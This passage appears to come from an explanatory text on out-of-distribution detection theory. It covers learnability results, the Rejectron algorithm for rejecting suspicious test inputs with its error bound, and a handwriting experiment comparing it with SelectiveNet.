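A minimum distance between known and unknown inputs is a more useful assumption. If every unknown input lies more than some distance τ from every known one, inputs stay within a bounded range, and the known classes are learnable, then a nearest-neighbour detector succeeds given enough training examples. Nearly every new known input will have a training example within τ, and no unknown input will. This supports using the previous section's distance limits to reject far unknowns. For near unknowns, which may overlap with the known classes, Fang and colleagues leave the question open.

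*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes the definition of learnability by letting the amount of data needed depend on the sources. Detection then becomes learnable in several settings where it was not before. But even under this weaker definition and without overlap, detection is not always learnable.

### A guarantee for arbitrary test inputs

These impossibility results assume that the learner does not see the test inputs in advance. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption and gives a guarantee for any test inputs, including ones chosen by an adversary who has studied the classifier. The learner needs a batch of unlabelled test inputs as large as its training set.

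Suppose the true rule assigns label B to one interval of the line and label A to everything else, and the training data happen to contain only As. The interval could lie in any gap between training examples, or beyond the last one. A learner would have to reject every gap to be safe, but if it can see the test inputs, it can reject only the gaps that contain many of them and label everything else A.

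Their algorithm, Rejectron, applies this idea to any family of two-class classifiers:

1. Train a classifier h that fits the training data.
2. Search the family for another classifier that agrees with h on all the training data but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree, and repeat the search until it finds nothing.

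The proof assumes that the true rule belongs to the family. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the accepted test inputs, the true rule would be a classifier of the kind the search looks for, so the algorithm could not have stopped. The algorithm never rejects a training example, so it rarely rejects new inputs from the same source. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

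With n training and n test inputs and a family of VC dimension d, both the share of test inputs mislabelled and the share of genuine known inputs rejected are, with probability 1 − δ, at most

√((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

For intervals, d is 2. At δ = 5%, the limit is 7.6% with 10,000 inputs of each kind and 0.9% with a million of each. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve much on this rate for every family.

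The guarantee allows isolated errors. A thousand test inputs at x = 20 could trigger a rejection, but one alone would not if ε allowed hundreds of mistakes. The guarantee also assumes that one correct labelling covers both training and test inputs. An input from an unknown class has no correct label on the list, so the limit on errors does not apply to it, although the algorithm may still reject a cluster of such inputs in a gap. Ambiguity also weakens the guarantee. If the best classifier in the family is wrong on 1% of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that both rates stay below about 3.5%.

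They tested a simplified version on handwriting. The training data were examples of eight lower-case letters, and half of each test set was more examples of those letters. The other half was capitals in one test set and, in the other, thousands of nearly identical copies of a few letters that the classifier had misclassified. A second classifier, trained to tell training inputs from test inputs, achieved low error and rejected few ordinary lower-case letters in both tests.

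SelectiveNet also had a low error rate on the capitals (0.8%), but it failed on the copies. Its rejection rule is set without using the test inputs, so it can't detect that one mistake occurs thousands of times.

This approach suits work that arrives in batches. If each input needs an immediate answer, the comparison can still run later, for example once a day on the images that a filter has passed. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of lung scans from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which might look normal individually but suspicious as a group. Recognising the new disease would have been valuable even after the classifier had mislabelled the first scans.
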